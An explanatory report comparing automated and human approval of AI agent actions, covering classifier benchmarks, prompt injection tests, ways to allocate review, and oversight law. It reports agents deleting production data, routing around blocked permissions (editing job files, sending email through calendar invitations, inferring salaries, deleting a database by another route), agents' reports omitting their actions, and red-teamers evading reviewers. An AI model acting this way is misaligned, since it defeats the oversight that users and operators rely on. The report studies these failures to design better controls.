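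Both products have changed since these tests. Auto mode's classifier was Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March and is now normally Sonnet 5. Auto-review ran on GPT-5.4 in April, although *Purpose-Built Agent Models* (2026) reports that its code had just begun to use a separate name for the reviewer. *Cyber-Capable Models and the Evaluation Containment Problem* (2026) reports that an update on 5 August gave Auto-review safer defaults for models with strong hacking skills.

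Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to compare the two products by running 720 prompt injection attempts against each of several models. None succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But only 0.09% succeeded against Claude models with no reviewer, so the models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks and left the classifier almost nothing to stop. Auto-review had more attacks to stop, since 19.03% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol without Auto-review or the sandbox.

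Red-teamers have also found ways to get harmful actions past both reviewers, and both companies say they have been fixing the weaknesses.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic has also compared auto mode with manual approval in ordinary use. It had a model grade Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, judging how much harm each session did and how clearly the user had asked for it. The model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

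These percentages cover only flagged sessions from accounts that had agreed to share their data, so they do not measure the risk of an average session. The comparison between modes could also be misleading. If Anthropic's systems tend to flag a session because the classifier blocked something, those sessions increase the auto mode total without adding any harm, which lowers that mode's percentage.

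Users also choose their mode. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, an Anthropic article about three customers, quotes a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode and checks each call by hand whenever a session touches production systems. If many people do the same, the manual group ends up with the riskiest work and would have more serious accidents even if its reviewers were better than the model. Assigning the mode at random would be a fairer test. The result is still useful because it comes from real work and agrees with the experiment with testers.

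### Independent tests

Outside researchers have mostly looked for conditions under which automated reviewers fail. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in April on requests whose scope was unclear. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 prompts about deleting branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and removing old files. Each prompt has a fixed list of what the user may change, and the forbidden items have names similar to the permitted ones. For example, a prompt might read "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention" on a cluster where several jobs look alike.

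The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them affected an item outside the user's list. Auto mode let 115 of those 142 through, a miss rate of 81.0%. Part of the cause was the second tier, in which file edits inside the project skip the classifier. The agent often couldn't find the proper command for a task, so it edited the project file that recorded the jobs or stored objects, which had the same effect in the test environment. These edits made up 36.8% of all the actions.

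Even among the actions that reached it, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. For branches, the agent used ordinary git commands, all of which reached the classifier, and it stopped 5 of 22 unsafe deletions. Anthropic's example of a blocked branch deletion is therefore not a reliable guide to what happens with similar requests. The classifier tended to allow deletions of a single wrong branch and was more likely to flag commands with many targets, as one would expect if it has no information about who owns a branch.

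Ji and colleagues stress that their rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they wrote the prompts to be borderline cases of what the user had authorised. Few real projects also keep live job records in an editable file. A model judged which actions were unsafe, though a person agreed with it on 44 of 50. The benchmark tested one agent model and an early version of the classifier.

Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, used 97 ordinary tasks outside programming, in banking, travel, chat and office work. They tested each defence on tool calls that the task didn't need. For a task that only raises a rent payment, one such call would pay a stranger and another would read the wrong file. They gave more weight to more harmful calls. By this measure, auto mode allowed 30.1% of the unneeded calls, while four research defences allowed between 8% and 13%.

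Auto mode was by far the least obstructive, though. It refused at most 2.5% of the calls permitted for a task and reduced the agent's task completion by 3.4 percentage points. One of the stricter defences reduced it by 35 points or more. The comparison is imperfect because auto mode judged each call without seeing the steps before it, and because the agent declined to propose some calls. Sharma and colleagues also found that when they put the instruction to make a call in the user's message, auto mode allowed every such call. It treated the message as consent, as instructed.

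A third study, *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), tested commands whose harm isn't visible in the text. One example is "make clean", which runs whatever steps a project's build file lists under that name. The researchers wrote 102 tasks in which a tool secretly damages a file, and paired each with a harmless version that uses the same request and command. With auto mode's design, 62.7% of the harmful tasks ended in damage. The researchers ran Anthropic's software with an OpenAI model as the classifier and GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent, so this result applies to the design and isn't a rate for the product.

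A stricter reviewer that read the whole conversation but didn't see what the commands did allowed less harm, but it also blocked 61.8% of the matched harmless tasks. The researchers' own system, Caper, runs each command in a copy of the workspace with no internet access and shows the reviewer what changed. If the reviewer refuses, Caper restores the earlier state. Replacing auto mode's classifier with Caper, using the same models, reduced damage from 62.7% of tasks to 6.9%, and Caper blocked 2% of the matched harmless tasks. On a broader set of 682 tasks, damage fell less, from 14.8% to 10.0%. A tool that detects the test run could still wait and do its damage later.

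### Should a model replace the person?

The case for automated review is that people often review commands poorly or not at all. Many users have switched the approval prompts off. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused only 13.6% of the commands that should have been stopped, while auto mode blocked 89% of them, and its rate didn't fall as sessions grew longer. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the tester approved, while testers stopped only 6 that it allowed. It also seldom interrupts, so people have less reason to turn it off.

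This argument is persuasive only for users who approve requests without reading them. Anthropic said in March that for someone who checks every action carefully, a change to auto mode is "arguably a regression". If such a person catches 95 of 100 dangerous actions and the classifier catches 83, switching raises the number missed from 5 to 17. The gap between how practitioners describe themselves and how the testers performed suggests that most people can't easily tell which group they belong to. The testers also saw ordinary approval prompts, so the experiment doesn't compare auto mode with people who see fewer or better requests.

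The argument also assumes that the classifier's errors are independent of the agent's, so that it can catch mistakes the agent misses. Auto mode's classifier comes from the same company as the agent it checks, and when the usual classifier model isn't available, Claude Code can fall back on the model running the session. If that model misinterprets a cleanup pattern as matching only abandoned branches, it may repeat the error when it reviews the command. Removing the agent's prose keeps the agent's justification from influencing the review, but the reviewer can still make the same mistake independently. None of the published tests measures how often this happens.

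Errors can overlap between people and models too. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so the missed commands were apparently harder for people to catch as well. Adding those testers as a second check would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

A model can also misjudge what the user has consented to. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. When one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", for instance, the classifier took this to cover a force push, which overwrites the shared history. In other cases it treated one earlier approval as permission for a similar action. Anthropic says it hasn't found a change to the classifier's instructions that fixes this without doing more harm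 than good. An attentive user has an advantage in judging consent that a better model may not remove.

Automated review also changes how much agents do. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the earlier default. A lower miss rate doesn't guarantee less harm if agents attempt more dangerous actions. On the experiment's figures, though, agents would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous actions before auto mode let through as many as the testers did. Teams that use auto mode merge about 25% more code changes, according to Anthropic, which suggests that activity increases by much less than that. For a team whose reviewers had been careful, a far smaller increase would cancel the benefit.

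Neither company presents its reviewer as a guarantee. Anthropic's documentation says auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and shouldn't replace review of sensitive operations. Trębacz and colleagues say the same of Auto-review and add that it doesn't defend against a model that deliberately hides its aims. Such a model could write a request that looks harmless, or cause harm inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check actions. For these cases they recommend other checks, such as monitoring the agent's reasoning.

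### From preview to default

Auto mode began as an optional preview, and Anthropic's launch announcement in March, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, recommended using it in isolated environments. On 14 August, the company made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans (Hall, *PSA*, 2026). Enterprise customers and cloud platforms kept manual approval at first, which gave administrators time to evaluate the feature (Help Net Security, *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions*, 2026). Recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan, except in organisations that Anthropic has configured for US health-privacy law.

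On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most other Claude apps the following week. It noted that its published safety data applied only to Claude Code. Mistakes in other apps can be harder to reverse. For example, nobody can recall an email once the recipient has read it. Auto mode let through a large share of the unneeded calls in Ajar's banking and office tasks, which are closer to the work done in these apps than Anthropic's coding tests.

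Some of the customers Vorwerck interviewed already did not let auto mode approve anything sent to other people. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, uses auto mode for all his coding but switches to manual approval before Claude posts a code review in his name. A manager at Garner Health configured auto mode not to approve Slack messages or emails.

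## How to allocate limited human review

Automated reviewers still leave some requests for people, whose time is limited. At the company with 100 agents, the agents make 2,000 tool calls an hour, but the three human reviewers can decide only about 100 requests an hour before waits grow long. People can therefore review about one call in twenty, and the company has to choose which ones.

One way to choose is to estimate how much loss a minute of review prevents. For a class of actions, that is

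V = p × L × c / t

where p is the chance that an action is harmful, L is the loss that remains after any recovery, c is the reviewer's catch rate, and t is the review time in minutes. With invented figures:

| Action | Chance of harm | Loss after recovery | Catch rate | Review time | Loss prevented per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete production data | 0.2% | £50,000 | 50% | 3 minutes | £16.67 |
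| Refund a customer | 2% | £40 | 75% | 30 seconds | £1.20 |
| Edit a file under version control | 5% | £5 | 50% | 1 minute | £0.13 |

The deletion is the least likely of the three actions to go wrong, but a minute spent reviewing it prevents about 14 times as much loss as a minute spent reviewing refunds. Few companies know these numbers, especially the catch rate, so most sort actions into rough tiers.

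### Tiers by reversibility and impact

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends three tiers. Low-risk, reversible actions run automatically, medium-risk actions run while an operator is notified, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a similar design for a security operations centre. The system can search logs freely. After a second agent checks its reasoning, it can also quarantine an inbox, which analysts can reverse. Other commands wait until an analyst clicks to approve them.

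Tiers work if the type of action predicts the harm. Anthropic (2026), in a submission to the US government, gives two cases where it doesn't. An agent without email access sends someone a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation, which looks like a minor edit. Another agent, barred from the personnel system, works out employees' salaries from budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage, and each of those reads would belong in the lowest tier.

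The middle tier also takes more attention than it seems to. If 140 of the 2,000 actions each hour produce a notice, and an operator needs 20 seconds to judge each notice, reviewing them takes about 47 minutes of every hour. An operator with other work will soon stop reading them.

Huang and Zhou point out a tradeoff in how finely to divide the tiers. A single category for all deletions would send every temporary file to a reviewer. Forty categories would fit the risks better, but someone would have to maintain them as the agents gained new tools.

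### What three companies told the US government

In March 2026, companies and other organisations filed more than 80 substantive comments with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology on securing AI agents. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*, several, including ServiceNow, Intuit and Okta, wanted human oversight to increase with the stakes. Microsoft, Anthropic and Perplexity also opposed asking a human to approve every action, but they proposed different triggers for asking.

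Microsoft argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. One of its examples was AI approvals in Copilot Studio, its product for building business agents. Microsoft says a model approves or rejects requests under the customer's own rules, while people can still oversee and finalise critical decisions.

Anthropic called approval of each action an important backstop, but expected it to work less well as agents take hundreds of actions per session. It wanted oversight to shift towards reviewing plans, flagging irreversible actions and having the model ask when it is unsure. In its usage data, Claude stopped to ask what the user meant in 16.4% of turns on the hardest work, more than double the share on the simplest. Anthropic concedes that Claude may not always stop at the right moments.

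Perplexity's *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) proposes, as a direction for research, that users set a risk threshold and that the agent ask for approval only when an action's estimated risk exceeds it. It also recommends at least one layer of fixed rules that blocks forbidden actions whatever the model produces.

Uncertainty is a weak trigger for human review when the agent is confidently wrong. In another of Anthropic's examples, a user tells an agent to delete "all emails from the last month and all emails from a specific person". The user means only that person's emails from the last month, but the agent deletes everything in either group. If the agent never notices the narrower reading, it has no reason to ask which one the user meant. Wang and colleagues found that Microsoft's Agent Framework already supports escalation based on the agent's confidence,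 so this weakness affects real products.

A different problem with risk thresholds, which Perplexity raises about attack detectors, is that even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when harmless cases vastly outnumber dangerous ones. Suppose 4 of the 2,000 actions each hour are dangerous, and a risk score flags 90% of those and 1% of the harmless ones. Reviewers then receive about 24 requests an hour, of which 3.6 are dangerous. Most are still harmless, but the dangerous share has risen from 0.2% to 15%, which should help because people miss fewer targets when targets are more common.

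All three companies sell agents, and fewer interruptions make agents easier to sell. Their arguments about fatigue are consistent with the evidence on reviewers, but their submissions don't show that the review triggers they prefer catch more dangerous actions.

### Standing rules and Yan's experiment

A standing rule saves review time only if its author can commit to an answer in advance. In an experiment on 4 and 5 August 2026, Yan tested whether people do this. The 113 participants were US residents who didn't work in the software industry.

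Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages. Yan compared three arrangements:

- Participants approved or denied every action.
- A model sorted the actions beforehand, let 8 run and sent 10 to the participant.
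- Participants first wrote four rules, for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Each rule was "allow", "ask" or "never".

| | Approve every action | Automated sorting | Self-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
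| Share approved when asked about overreach | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The rules did worst, mainly because most of them left the decision to the participant. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and 16 of the 35 people chose it for all four of their rules. The "ask" rules sent 199 overreach actions back to participants, who approved 133. Only 15 overreach actions ran under an "allow" rule. The rules also saved little time, because participants had to write them first.

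The categories partly explain this, because a participant who chose "never" for all four would have blocked every overreach action but also 6 of the 11 required ones. They don't explain the rule on private information. Every action it covered was overreach, and 23 of the 35 participants still chose "ask". That choice was understandable, since they couldn't know in advance which actions would come up. Participants had also said before the task whether they would want certain kinds of action. When a prompt later proposed an overreach action of a kind they had said "never" to, they approved it in 24 of 56 cases.

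It is less clear why people with rules approved more of what they saw. Those who wanted a firm ban could choose "never" and receive no prompts, so the people left answering prompts were more permissive. But even if participants had received prompts for all 31 overreach actions that "never" rules blocked, and had refused every one, they would still have approved 58%. Perhaps people who have just written a rule feel protected by it and look less closely at the prompt, but Yan's data can't show whether they do.

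The automated sorting result is relevant to Microsoft's proposal. The model escalated all seven overreach actions to the participant, but participants approved 46% of them. Better escalation can't improve safety much if reviewers approve the overreach actions they receive.

Yan assigned people to groups at random for the first 100 submissions, then recruited extra people for the rules group alone, so 19 of its 35 members were not randomly assigned. Among the 94 people from the random phase, the rules group blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action. In the full sample, that gap was 20 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 8 to 32. The gap between the rules group and the automated sorting group was 14.5 points, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

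The session was also short, about 11 minutes on average, and involved no real money or messages. Eighteen prompts are too few to tire anyone, which favours the method of approving each action individually. Standing rules might save more time over months, because people write them once. Yan's definition of overreach is also broad. It includes calling the airport to confirm the flight, which most participants approved and many people would welcome. Leaving that action out lowers the approval rates to 32%, 40% and 61%, but the rules group remains the most permissive.

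Yan suggests showing users examples of the prompts an "ask" rule will produce before they choose it. The system could also propose narrower rules for the user to confirm, such as allowing messages to one recipient after the user has repeatedly approved them. These would be easier to commit to than a rule about all messages, though the user might have given those repeated approvals without reading the prompts.

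A rule also works only if the system recognises the actions it covers. In a separate test of the proxy described earlier, Yan simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. The proxy failed to stop 14% of the tools that belonged to a forbidden type and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending low-confidence cases to the user reduced the share of forbidden tools it missed only to 11%, because the proxy made most of its mistakes with high confidence.

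### Random sampling

Reviewing actions at random is a poor way to stop harm. If 4 of 2,000 actions an hour are dangerous, 100 random reviews an hour will include a dangerous action about once every five hours. A reviewer with a 50% catch rate will stop one about every ten hours. With the risk score in the earlier example, the same reviewer would stop 1.8 an hour with a quarter as many reviews.

Sampling is more useful for checking the actions that nobody reviews. Suppose a company spends 10 reviews an hour on actions that its rules let through, and reviewers find nothing wrong in the 400 they check over a 40-hour week. If they would have recognised every harmful action, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.75% of the actions let through are harmful. That still allows up to 15 harmful actions an hour. If the reviewers would have missed half of the harmful actions, the limit doubles.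 A sample this size can expose a badly drawn rule if 5% of the actions it lets through are harmful, but it will probably miss a fault that appears once in 10,000 actions.

Reviewers can check randomly selected actions after they have run, so the reviews delay nobody and the reviewer can see what each action did. Random selection also makes it harder for an attacker to learn which actions go unreviewed. The company can sample more heavily from actions that involve new rules and tools, where it knows least.

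### Limits on speed

Perplexity's fixed rules include rate limits, for example on financial transactions and file deletions. A rate limit gives someone time to notice a problem. If Summer Yue's mail server had allowed only 20 deletions an hour, most of the 200 or more emails would still have been in her inbox when she reached the computer.

A rate limit should count the items affected rather than the actions taken, because harm doesn't always grow with the number of actions. A single command can drop a whole database, and one call to a batch tool can delete 5,000 files. The limit should also cover all agents together, because a limit of 20 deletions an hour for each of 100 agents permits 2,000 an hour in total.

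The company can also limit approval requests. One request per agent per hour would match the reviewers' capacity of 100. But this would give agents a reason to put ten changes into one script, which takes longer to read. A limit on total review time, like the one Naito proposes, would avoid this incentive.

### Staging and digests

Staging lets an action go ahead in a form that someone can still reverse. For example, deleted files go to a trash folder for 30 days, or an email waits in the outbox for ten minutes. For reversible actions, Yan proposes a short countdown during which the user can cancel, and an option to undo the action afterwards.

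This way, people spend time only on the actions they object to. Suppose agents move 1,000 files to the trash and 8 of those moves are mistakes. If colleagues notice that 6 of those 8 files are missing and restore them within 30 days, the company loses 2 files and spends almost no time on review. Reading all 1,000 requests at 90 seconds each would take 25 hours, and reviewers who catch half of the mistakes would let 4 through.

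Staging deletions in a trash folder works only if someone notices a mistake before the files are permanently deleted and the agent can't empty the trash itself. Human review before deletion is therefore better for files that nobody opens until the annual audit. Staging also can't help once an agent has published a password.

A digest is a summary of past actions that a person reads later. Perplexity suggests periodic summaries of what the agent did, the risks involved and the decisions made under the rules. Digests can show patterns that no single request contains. A reviewer might approve each of forty £15 refunds, but a daily digest would show that all forty went to the same bank account.

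The digest lists actions that have already happened, so it suits only harm that people can repair or that builds up slowly. It needs to come from the mediator's log, since agents' own reports leave out most of what they did. It also has to be selective, because 2,000 actions an hour adds up to 16,000 in an eight-hour day, and a manager may read for ten minutes. Choosing what to include raises the same questions as sorting actions into tiers.

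### A second reviewer

For a few actions, such as deleting a production database, a company may want two people to approve each request. If each reviewer catches 50% of bad requests and their errors are independent, together they catch 75%. Adding a second reviewer for 10 requests an hour uses 10 of the company's 100 reviews.

It is hard to keep two reviewers independent. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) warns of agents spreading requests across several reviewers who each assume the others will catch problems. If knowing about the other reviewer lowers each person's catch rate from 50% to 30%, the pair catches 51%, so the company pays two reviewers for about the same protection as one careful reviewer. Hiding the first decision until the second reviewer has answered prevents simple copying, but both can still miss the same problem, which is likely when they read the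 same uninformative request. The second reviewer adds more by checking a different source, such as asking the database's owner whether anyone still uses it.

### Measuring whether the queue works

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* examines failures such as oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene. A saturated queue may look healthy in the log, because approvals keep arriving. Several measurements can reveal the problem, though most are ambiguous on their own.

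The first measure is the age of the oldest waiting request. AWS recommends monitoring the number of requests in the queue to detect a backlog, but 20 waiting requests could mean a delay of ten minutes or three hours. A team can compare age directly with how long someone can still undo the action or use the approval safely.

The time a reviewer spends on a decision shows whether they could have read the request. The company has to start timing when the reviewer opens the request, not when it arrives. Yan's participants took about eight seconds per decision when they approved every action, which is enough time to read a one-line description in plain language but not a 200-line script. The company should compare the time with the length of the request, because a fast decision on a folder listing doesn't show that the reviewer skipped reading it. A long time doesn't prove that the reviewer read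 the request either, because reviewers who know they are being timed can leave it open while they do something else.

The override rate, the share of proposals that reviewers refuse or change, is most useful when broken down by type of action. If reviewers have approved 2,000 test runs in a row without a change, the company might let test runs go ahead without approval. But the same record could come from reviewers who approve everything. Planted dangerous requests, like those in Anthropic's experiment, help show whether reviewers are doing this. The mediator must recognise the planted requests and block them even if the reviewer approves.

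### How many planted requests?

Suppose a manager wants to know whether a reviewer catches 15% of dangerous requests, about the rate in Anthropic's experiment, or 50%. The manager plants n requests and concludes that the rate is 50% if the reviewer refuses at least k of them. If each decision is independent, the binomial distribution gives the chance of a wrong conclusion:

| Planted requests (n) | Refusals needed (k) | A 15% reviewer passes | A 50% reviewer fails |
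|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 16% | 19% |
| 10 | 4 | 5% | 17% |
| 18 | 6 | 4% | 5% |

Eighteen planted requests are therefore enough to keep both errors below 5%. On average, the weaker reviewer would refuse about 3 of them and the stronger one 9. Smaller differences take far more requests, about 270 to tell a 40% refusal rate from a 50% one with the same confidence.

Each of the company's three reviewers sees about 33 requests an hour. If one request in 200 is planted, a reviewer needs 108 hours, or nearly three working weeks, to see 18 planted requests. Planting one in 50 cuts this to 27 hours. But dangerous requests are then less rare, so reviewers may become more alert than they would be in an ordinary queue, which would make the test overstate their usual catch rate. Pooling the three reviewers' results is faster but can hide a reviewer who approves everything.

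The planted requests should also vary. Eighteen copies of one command test only whether the reviewer recognizes that command, and the reviewer will expect it after the first few. Even a varied set covers only the dangers its designers thought of, so a reviewer who catches every planted deletion may still approve an email containing confidential figures.

Planted requests can also help set a load limit for each reviewer. If reviewers catch 50% of them during the first 60 requests of a shift and 30% afterwards, the company could stop each person at 60 and move them to other work. Turan's simulation assumed this kind of decline, and a company could measure its own. Confirming a drop from 50% to 30% would take about 130 planted requests from each part of the shift, so the company would need to combine results from many shifts. Like any cap on review, a load limit also needs a default for the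 requests above it.

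## When an approval counts as human control

After an approved action does damage, the log usually shows who approved it and when. A company may then argue that because a person approved the action, a person controlled it. That follows only if the person could have recognised a good reason to stop the action and then stopped it. Five things must have been true when the reviewer clicked:

- The reviewer was free to refuse.
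- The reviewer had the information needed to judge the action.
- The reviewer had enough time to use that information.
- The reviewer paid attention to the request.
- A refusal would have stopped the action.

If each of these five conditions held for 90% of approvals, independently of the others, all five would hold for only 59%. Failures would probably overlap, because hurried reviewers also tend to be inattentive. That would raise the share, but never above 90%.

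None of these premises requires the reviewer to be right. A reviewer who studies a deletion for ten minutes, understands it and wrongly approves it was still in control. Clicking through 200 harmless requests without reading them isn't control, even though every approval is correct. A low catch rate suggests that at least one premise is false, but doesn't show which.

### Approvals without control

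A "deny" button gives reviewers little control if they expect trouble for using it. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, gives the example of a firm that assesses claims for insurers and tells its staff not to favour policyholders too often. The log would show an assessor's decision but not that instruction. Dan Leiva, who runs an advisory firm, similarly says in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions* that nobody will stop a system if they are penalised for doing so.

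The pressure can also come from the machine's output. In another of the Dutch examples, an assessor interviews a job applicant and doubts their leadership skills, but an algorithm has given the applicant a 9 based on a cover letter. The assessor may defer to the score because an impression is harder to defend than a number.

The log also doesn't show when a reviewer lacked relevant information. Suppose an algorithm flags a warehouse employee for clocking in late. An assessor who sees only the clock data would confirm the flag, but would dismiss it if they knew the employee had been at the dentist. In the earlier invoice example, the reviewer could approve sending report.csv to the auditor without learning that it contained the raw rows.

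A reviewer with enough time and information may still not look. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, found this in its study of automated hiring tools. In a case study from its *Meaningful human involvement*, a manager is trained to review every candidate's score but reads the "green" candidates and only glances at the "red" ones before rejecting them. Only the green candidates get a human decision, although the same person clicked for both groups. Most of Anthropic's testers likewise approved a plainly dangerous command.

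A refusal may also fail to stop the action, because the queue may already have timed out and run it, or the agent may reach the same result another way. Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, describes an agent that is asked to upgrade a database and becomes fixed on deleting and recreating it. When it lacks permission, it looks for another route (The Next Web, *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*).

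All this assumes that a person clicked "approve", but no one can confirm that from the log if an agent uses that person's account, as at Bashi AI.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The American health insurer Cigna was using bulk approval before AI agents were common. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), Patrick Rucker of The Capitol Forum and Maya Miller and David Armstrong of ProPublica described a system called PXDX, which compared the diagnosis on a claim with the tests and treatments Cigna accepted for that diagnosis. When they didn't match, a Cigna doctor signed the denial, often in a batch with many others. According to internal records, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

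That adds up to about 100 hours of work. The time per claim may have varied, since the doctors might have read a few claims closely and signed the rest unread. But if they had spent all 100 hours reading claims for one minute each, they would have read 6,000, or 2% of the total. The doctors can't have examined most of these claims, however skilled or diligent they were.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PXDX speeds up payment for common, low-cost procedures, that it simply matches codes and doesn't use AI, and that it denies nobody care because the review takes place after treatment. These points could justify an automatic check, since a doctor may have little to add if a mismatched code is enough to decide the claim. But they don't justify presenting the result as a doctor's judgement, and a patient who has already been treated may still have to pay for the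 treatment.

Members of Cigna plans in California sued the company in July 2023, arguing that it had let an algorithm make decisions about medical necessity that their plans reserved for a doctor. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed part of the case and let the rest continue. At that stage a judge asks only whether the allegations would support a claim if they were true, so the ruling didn't settle how the doctors had worked.

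### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), these include systems used in hiring, credit scoring, medicine and critical areas of education and public administration. The Act would probably cover an agent that rejects job applicants, but not one that tidies a programmer's code branches.

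The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as amended in July 2026. Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
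- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- interrupt the system and bring it to a safe halt.

This list covers information, the power to refuse and the effect of a refusal, but time and attention get less protection. Article 14 requires oversight to be in proportion to the risk but sets no limit on how many decisions one person may oversee. Its provision on automation bias is about awareness, which is a weak safeguard, since the students in the app-store experiment knew what to reject and still got worse at rejecting it.

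Remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list, has a stricter rule. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Separate checks matter because a second reviewer who simply follows the first adds little. But EU or national law can waive the two-person check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. A wrong match in those fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border.

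None of this is binding yet. Under the 2026 amendment, the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. How strict the rules are in practice will depend partly on how authorities test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether the oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists, but testing whether anyone would press it in time takes something like the planted requests described earlier.

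### "Meaningful" involvement in data protection law

European data protection law already applies, and it addresses more directly whether a person took part in a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. According to EU guidelines quoted by the Dutch Data Protection Authority, an organisation can't escape the rule by "fabricating human involvement", and oversight has to be more than "a token gesture".

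The Dutch draft turns this into questions for whoever designs the review: can assessors consider circumstances the algorithm leaves out, and can they correct its data? It also treats workload, timing and routine as parts of the design. The regulator published its final guidance on 23 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

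In August 2026 the same regulator fined Uber €824,990,000, mainly for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings between 2018 and 2022. Uber has since stopped the violations and has appealed, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. A spokesperson quoted by Sterling in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* said the company's policies include human reviews.

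CNIL, the French regulator, worked on the Uber case and cites a "complete absence of human intervention" in *Automated decisions* (2026). The fine is therefore little guide to how a regulator would treat a reviewer who approves requests too quickly. A law firm's reading in Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making* goes further, saying that human review must be able to change the outcome and that the Dutch regulator found Uber's could not.

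*Part 5 Data protection and privacy* of the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Such decisions are often lawful, but the organisation must inform the people affected and let them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data.

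The Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process includes no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". Any working approval prompt provides that opportunity, even if nobody reads the request, whereas the ordinary UK test would require someone to consider it.

The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft of 31 March, explains what makes human involvement meaningful. The reviewer should assess the decision while the review can still affect the outcome, and should have both the ability to influence the decision and the authority to change it. They should also understand the system and take the relevant facts into account. This applies to every decision about a person. Occasional spot checks aren't enough, because the decisions nobody checks have no human involvement.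 The same is true of random sampling, although it can help a company estimate its error rate.

Organisations should also record how the person was involved, which a name and a time would hardly show. The ICO had taken a similar position in 2019, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). If reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't demonstrate a genuine assessment, their decisions may count as solely automated. An approval rate of 97% would not by itself put decisions in that category, but it would give a regulator a reason to ask for evidence.

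The ICO's consultation on the draft closed on 29 May 2026. Final guidance was due in the summer, and a statutory code, which courts must take into account, is not expected before 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. The older guidance stays in place until the ICO finalises the new version.

On 8 October the ICO also asked for evidence about AI agents. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the ICO expects organisations to choose an agent's level of autonomy deliberately and to set approval thresholds in proportion to the risk. The ICO mentions human approval for high-risk actions as an emerging practice and suggests registering every agent to an owner.

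### Does required oversight excuse bad systems?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. Green surveyed 41 policies and found that they rely on people to do things that research suggests people can't do reliably, such as spotting an algorithm's errors. A government can then justify adopting a tool too unreliable to act alone by promising that an official will make the final decision. If the tool does harm, the official can take the blame.

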